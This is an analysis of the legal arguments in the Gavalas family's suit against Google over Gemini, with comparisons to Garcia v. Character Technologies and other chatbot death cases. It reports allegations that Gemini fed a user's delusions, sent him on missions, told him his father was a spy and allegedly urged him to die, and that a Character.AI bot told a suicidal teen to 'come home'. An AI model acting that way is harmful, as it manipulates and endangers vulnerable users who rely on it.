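Google has argued in court that the Gavalas family should lose even if Gemini wrote everything the complaint quotes. In its motion to dismiss, the company contended that the family is really suing over words, that product liability law does not cover words, and that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech limits such suits. The family replied that a chatbot's output is not speech. The judge does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

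### The three briefs

This account of the briefs relies mainly on short summaries by MLex, a legal news service, which give each side's main arguments but not the precedents it cited. MLex reported the motion on 13 May in *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026). *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026), from Mealey's, dates the motion 15 May, possibly because Google filed a corrected version. The family opposed the motion in June, and Google replied in July.

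A judge considering a motion to dismiss takes the facts alleged in the complaint as true. For now, the judge therefore assumes that Gemini sent the quoted messages, that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times and that no human stepped in. The judge does not have to accept the complaint's legal conclusions, such as the claim that Gemini is a defective product.

A ruling for either side would therefore not establish what happened. If the family wins, the case moves on to the exchange of evidence, and Google can still dispute every fact. If Google wins, the judge will have decided only that the law offers no remedy for the facts as alleged. Rinkerman gives the same caution in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (2026) about the earlier ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which many commentators treated as a landmark. *Garcia* is the closest precedent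 to the Gavalas case, and Google was a defendant there too.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who lived in Florida and had formed a romantic attachment to a Character.AI chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character. According to Tech Justice Law, a legal group that represents his parents, the app did not activate meaningful safeguards when he expressed suicidal thoughts, and a character told him to "come home" just before he died.

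In January 2025, the defendants (Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google and Alphabet) asked the court to dismiss the case. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment bars liability for harmful speech, as courts had held in suits over music, films, television and video games. It also argued that product liability law does not apply to a service or to intangible ideas. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* reports that Google, by contrast, said it had played no part in the boy's suicide.

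On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida, let most of the claims proceed. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law.

Rinkerman's *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (2026) sets out the judge's reasoning on product liability. She accepted that courts do not usually treat ideas, images or words as products. But she found that the harmful conversations were only possible because of the alleged design defects in the app, so she treated Character.AI as a product "so far as" the claims arose from those defects and not from ideas or expressions within the app.

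Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. According to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025), she explained that the companies "fail to articulate" why words strung together by a language model are speech. Tech Justice Law overstates the ruling by describing it as a finding that outputs are not protected speech because they lack human intention. Conway left the question open, and the companies could have raised it again with more evidence.

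Conway kept Google in the case on two theories. The first was that Google was liable as the maker of a component. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and intellectual property to Character.AI, and that the app could not have run without Google's processors. The second was that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Garcia pointed to internal Google reports on the dangers of LaMDA, the Google language model on which she said the app was based. Conway found that these allegations, if true, could support an inference that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. A Google spokesperson said the company strongly disagreed with the decision.

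The Gavalas family needs neither theory, because Google built and ran Gemini itself. Google therefore cannot repeat its defence that another company made the chatbot.

Defendants usually cannot appeal against a refusal to dismiss until the case ends, unless the judge certifies the question for an early appeal. The *Garcia* defendants asked Conway to certify an early appeal. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), by the free speech organisation FIRE, argued that the First Amendment protects AI output and that an appeals court should consider the matter immediately. Conway refused the defendants' request in July 2025.

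The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026 but disclosed few of its terms. Google and Character Technologies also settled with other families, including the plaintiffs in *Montoya v. Character Technologies*, a Colorado case. Fortune (2026) reported that the filings contained no admission of liability.

The settlements ended the chance of an appeal, so no higher court has reviewed Conway's reasoning. Her decision does not bind other judges, though a California judge could find her reasoning persuasive. She also applied Florida law on the product question, while the Gavalas family relies at least partly on California law.

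### Whether the family is suing over output or design

Google first argues that although the complaint contains various allegations about Gemini's design, its claims are really based on what the chatbot wrote. Much in the complaint supports this argument. It describes messages in which Gemini sent Gavalas to the storage centre, told him his father was a spy and allegedly urged him to die. There would be no lawsuit if Gemini had used the same voice, memory and persona to discuss video games.

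The family's lawyers answered in their opposition that a company has no right to "foist" a dangerous, defectively designed product on the public just because it mimics human language, according to MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026). In the complaint, as quoted by 9to5Google, they allege that Google's choices to keep users emotionally engaged "spurred a four-day descent" into the missions and his death.

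Both arguments are too broad if taken to their limit. Every message from a chatbot results from how its developer designed it, so the family's approach could turn any complaint about a chatbot's words into a design claim. Google's approach could do the reverse to almost any design claim, because a chatbot's design affects users mostly through words. A judge who wants a middle position needs some way to separate design claims from complaints about words.

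One test is whether Google could have fixed the alleged defect without deciding which ideas Gemini may express. The result differs for each feature in the complaint.

The family's best example is the lack of any response to the 38 flags. The family says Google's software had already labelled the account's messages as sensitive. Sending some of them to a trained employee would not have changed anything Gemini wrote. Google could object that flagging messages requires judging their content, but the alleged failure came after the software had done so.

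Voice also passes the test, since Google could remove Gemini Live's alleged detection of emotion without changing the opinions Gemini expresses. According to AI Law Wiki, the family alleges that Google engineered the voice feature to make people talk for longer. To prove causation, they would still have to show that speaking aloud made the delusion worse than typing would have.

The persona is much harder to classify. A rule that Gemini must step out of a story when the user sincerely asks whether it is real would apply whatever the story's subject, while a ban on professing love or claiming to be conscious would restrict particular content. The allegation that Google built the chatbot to "never break character" is closer to the first kind of rule, so the family's lawyers would do well to emphasise it over the romance.

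Conway's decision in *Garcia* would help the family with all three features, because she allowed claims about an app's defects even though the harm came through conversation. She relied partly on *Brookes v. Lyft*, a 2022 Florida case brought by someone a Lyft driver had struck. The court held that the Lyft app was a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app rather than any idea in it. *Brookes* was an easier case, though, because nobody alleged that the app had persuaded anyone to do anything.

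### Whether product liability law covers a chatbot

Second, Google argues that courts developed product liability for tangible products, and that it doesn't suit intangible ideas and their effect on the people who receive them. According to MLex, Google told the judge that courts have consistently rejected claims like the family's, partly to avoid "difficult" First Amendment questions. Mealey's adds that Google called a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" unsuitable for such claims.

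Older cases support this. In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), a mother alleged that the video game *Mortal Kombat* inspired another player to stab her son. A federal court in Connecticut dismissed the product claim because the alleged harm came from the game's expressive ideas. Conway cited the case in *Garcia* for the general rule before she distinguished the app's design from its content.

A judge in California is more likely to start with *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a 1991 decision by the federal appeals court that covers the state. Two people became seriously ill after using an encyclopedia to identify wild mushrooms. The court held that the information in a book is not a product, because product liability law concerns tangible things. It also held that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. Google's wording is close to this reasoning, whether or not it cited the case.

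Parts of *Winter* could also help the family. The court accepted that aeronautical charts can be products because pilots use them as tools, and it suggested that software that fails to work as designed might also be a product. Gemini is software, and Google says it designed Gemini not to encourage self-harm. The publisher in *Winter* also had not written or tested the encyclopedia's contents, whereas Google trained Gemini and measured how often it broke safety policies.

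The point about dynamic outputs is weaker than it sounds. Gemini may write a different reply each time, but the model, memory system and voice mode are much the same for every user on the same plan, and a design defect claim could concern those common parts. Google also compares versions of Gemini using standard tests, which would be pointless if the design had no effect on the outputs.

Whether a chatbot is a product or a service is a separate dispute. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in court, according to a National Law Review commentary, which argues that this description would decide the issue if a court accepted it. Strict liability generally applies only to products, but a service provider can still be negligent. If the judge in the Gavalas case agreed with Google only that Gemini is a service, the family could lose their product claims and still pursue a negligence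 claim.

The failure-to-warn claim could also be difficult. In *Garcia* it survived because the mother said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. Jonathan Gavalas was an adult, so Google would have had to warn him directly. A warning in August might have made him cautious about what the chatbot told him. But by late September, according to the complaint, he believed federal agents were following him, and he might have taken a warning as part of the plot.

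Google also argued that Joel Gavalas had not alleged any basis for his claims under California's unfair competition law. A private plaintiff can sue under this law only if an unfair business practice cost them money or property. Jonathan's subscription fees may qualify as a loss, but the family would need to connect them to a specific unfair or misleading practice.

### Refusals as editorial judgements

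In its July reply, Google argued that the family cannot base a claim on a supposed "hazard" in the words and ideas that people exchange with a general-purpose AI model, or on "editorial judgments about when Gemini should refuse to respond" (MLex, *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case*, 2026). The second argument likens those judgments to a newspaper's decisions about what to print, which the Constitution protects.

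This argument depends on people at Google having made expressive choices. EFF and CDT (2025), two digital rights groups, described how developers could make such choices in a brief they filed in *Garcia*. Developers select and label the training data, reward some responses over others during reinforcement learning, and write the system prompt, and the groups regard each step as developer expression. Google's published policies for Gemini fit that description fairly well, because people wrote them and they reflect a view about what the chatbot should say.

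The US Supreme Court gave some support to this idea in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws on content moderation. The majority wrote that a social media company engages in expression when it applies its own standards to decide which posts to display. But it did not decide whether the same is true when an algorithm only gives users what their behaviour suggests they want. Justice Amy Coney Barrett added that the answer might change if a company's owners leave these decisions to AI. In *Garcia*, Conway relied on Barrett's opinion, according to Tech Justice Law.

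The Gavalas family allege that the chatbot gave a lonely man whatever kept him talking, which is close to the situation the majority left open. Their lawyers replied to Google that "deliberate design choices" do not turn computer-generated outputs into expressive conduct.

The argument about editorial judgement is strongest against the family's request that Gemini refuse all chats about self-harm. A court order requiring this would dictate when Google's chatbot must decline to speak. It would also affect people who want to talk about a friend's suicide or their own recovery.

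This argument is much less convincing for the messages Gavalas allegedly received. Google's written rules prohibited encouraging suicide, so if Gemini encouraged it anyway, nobody at Google had decided that he should read those words. Google would probably answer that a newspaper's free speech rights also cover articles its editors later regret. But a person wrote the newspaper article, and an editor could have read it before it was published.

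The argument fits the other alleged features even less well. Choosing whether to use an expressive voice has little to do with refusing to answer. Failing to act on flags is also not a decision about what to publish, unless Google can show that it chose to let such conversations continue so that users would be free to have them.

### Free speech and the rights of users

The family's broadest argument is that Gemini's outputs are "not speech at all" because they come from a machine, not a human being. If the judge agreed, the First Amendment would not apply to those outputs.

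The First Amendment can apply in a private lawsuit because a court that orders someone to pay damages for speech is using government power. Google argues in its July brief that the amendment's protection extends beyond speakers, and that it also bars the government from interfering in the marketplace of ideas or forcing companies to censor how people use "expressive tools" such as Gemini. On this view, Gemini would not need free speech rights of its own, because its users have a right to receive information and to use tools to express themselves.

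That is probably Google's best answer to the family. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* gives the example that the government could require chatbots to recognise only two genders if their outputs had no protection. Most people would call such a law censorship, even though no human writes the individual replies. Conway accepted in *Garcia* that Character Technologies could invoke its users' rights, although she declined to hold that the output was speech.

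The family may not need to go that far, because the First Amendment does not protect every use of words, even if Gemini's outputs are speech. A commentary on the settlements published by AEI, a Washington think tank, argues that the First Amendment does protect chatbot output. It argues that this would defeat most such claims, including negligence, unless the plaintiffs could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence, which asks whether the speaker intended to produce imminent lawless action and was likely to do so. Intent is hard to establish when the speaker is a language model.

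Two older California cases suggest another argument. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The state's supreme court upheld a verdict against the station and rejected its First Amendment defence. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), parents blamed Ozzy Osbourne's music for their son's suicide. An appeals court ruled against them, distinguishing a recording made for the general public from the radio station's live urging of particular listeners.

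Gemini's alleged messages resemble the radio contest more than the record because the chatbot addressed one man by name, answered what he said and told him where to drive. Neither earlier case involved words written by a machine, and Google could argue that the radio station knew exactly what it was broadcasting. Still, the comparison would let a judge rule for the family without deciding that a chatbot's output is never speech.

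The effect on users' rights also varies by feature. Many adults want a chatbot that can play a lover, and if a court treated the persona itself as a defect, people it has never harmed might lose it. Removing emotion detection from the voice mode would not change what users can say or hear. Sending flagged chats to a reviewer would not block any ideas, but it would reduce privacy and might discourage people from speaking freely.

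The type of remedy also matters. An order for Google to redesign Gemini would affect everyone who uses it. Damages for one death would affect users less directly, but a large award might lead companies to restrict lawful conversations to avoid similar lawsuits.

### Other chatbot cases in 2026

Other courts have so far done little to resolve these arguments. In April, US District Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a federal suit against OpenAI over the deaths of Suzanne Adams and her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that OpenAI had requested this because of similar proceedings in state court. Seeborg found too little overlap to justify it. He sits in the same federal district as the Gavalas court, but his ruling addressed which court should hear the claims, not speech or product liability.

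Soelberg's estate is among the plaintiffs in the federal suit, while Edelson PC sued in state court on behalf of Adams's estate. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the state court combined the Adams case with a dozen others against OpenAI. A state court decision on whether ChatGPT is a product could be relevant in federal court, because both courts may have to apply California law.

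A similar dispute is under way in Florida over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss one suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. A victim's widow has made much the same reply on free speech as the Gavalas family, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

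One of the Florida suits, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, includes a claim of negligent entrustment, which might also have suited the Gavalas case. Negligent entrustment means giving something dangerous to a person who cannot be trusted to handle it safely. Vandana Joshi's lawyers argue that OpenAI could have suspended or restricted the gunman's account and did not. Because the claim concerns continued access to the account, a court could consider it without treating any single message as defective. Published lists of the Gavalas claims do not include negligent entrustment, although the allegation about the 38 flags would support a similar claim.

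A second Gemini case is also in the California federal courts. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes how a North Carolina couple's suit, apparently the *Emma* case, was removed there. If the Gavalas judge rules first, both sides in that case will probably cite the decision.

Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) said in March that court rulings could force companies to tighten safeguards even without new legislation. So far, the *Garcia* settlement and the slow pace of the other cases have left companies with little guidance on which safeguards the law requires.

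### Section 230, causation and the terms of service

The published summaries of Google's briefs do not mention three defences that one might expect. Google may have raised them in parts of the briefs that the summaries omit, and it could still use at least some of them later.

The first is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides. It fits a chatbot poorly because Gemini generated the messages itself. It would also be hard to reconcile with Google's free speech argument, since Google would have to say that the messages were someone else's content while claiming that they reflected its own editorial judgement.

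According to National Law Review, a Section 230 defence is highly unlikely to succeed for AI companies, partly because plaintiffs now focus on design features. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the federal appeals court for California allowed such a claim from parents who alleged that a Snapchat filter displaying a user's speed had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast before a fatal crash. Joshi's lawyers still argued against a Section 230 defence in their complaint, before OpenAI had raised it.

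Causation is a more promising defence for Google, but it usually depends on evidence, so it may be more useful after the motion to dismiss. OpenAI made a similar argument in the Raine case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Google could point to Gavalas's arrest, divorce and money troubles, and to the crisis referrals. But his lawyers say he had no history of mental illness, and his alleged delusions were about Gemini itself. It would be hard to argue that he would have driven to the storage centre without the chatbot.

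Google could also rely on its terms of service and say that Gavalas broke the Prohibited Use Policy, much as OpenAI accused Raine of misusing ChatGPT. This argument would be unappealing to a jury, and it would also be weak if the family could show that Gemini introduced the idea of his death.

### Whether Google's public and legal positions conflict

Google has publicly presented its safeguards as protection for people in distress, but in court it describes decisions about when Gemini should refuse as editorial judgements.

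A safeguard can be both a protection and an editorial choice, as when a newspaper prints a hotline number beneath a report on suicide. Google's decision to keep Gemini talking to people in crisis is the same kind of judgement. Google did not say in its statement that anyone could sue if the safeguards failed.

Google's public language and its legal argument imply different views of the company's responsibility. The public language encourages people to think of Gemini as a product that experts have made safe, like a car or a medicine. If the legal argument succeeds in full, users would have little recourse when Gemini's safeguards fail, however carelessly Google designed them. Readers of the March statement would be unlikely to expect such limited recourse.

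A sharper conflict is that the words "not perfect" in Google's statement implied an error, while an editorial judgement is a deliberate choice. Google can argue that its general policy on refusals is a choice and that a particular message was an error, but constitutional protection for the policy does not obviously extend to the error. The family can make this point because they are suing over the messages that got through as well as the policy.

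The editorial argument also does not cover every safeguard Google has described. A decision to refuse is arguably about speech, but a hotline card, a break reminder or a review by a trained employee need not change Gemini's answers. If the judge accepts that refusals are editorial, the family could still argue that Google carelessly failed to provide these other safeguards.

### The status of the case

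Google's July reply is the latest known filing. There appears to have been no hearing or ruling on the motion by early December 2026, although the docket may contain orders that no news outlet has covered. A wait of nearly five months is long but not extraordinary for a motion that raises new constitutional questions.

It is also unclear which judge will decide the motion to dismiss. Virginia K. DeMarchi, the judge first assigned, is a magistrate judge and can rule on it only if all parties consent. If either side declined, the court would have had to reassign the case to a district judge.

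The judge could dismiss the whole suit, let all of it proceed or divide the claims, perhaps by allowing the negligence claim and rejecting the one for strict product liability. If the judge dismisses the suit, the family would probably get a chance to amend the complaint and could eventually appeal. A higher court could then consider the question left unresolved when *Garcia* settled.
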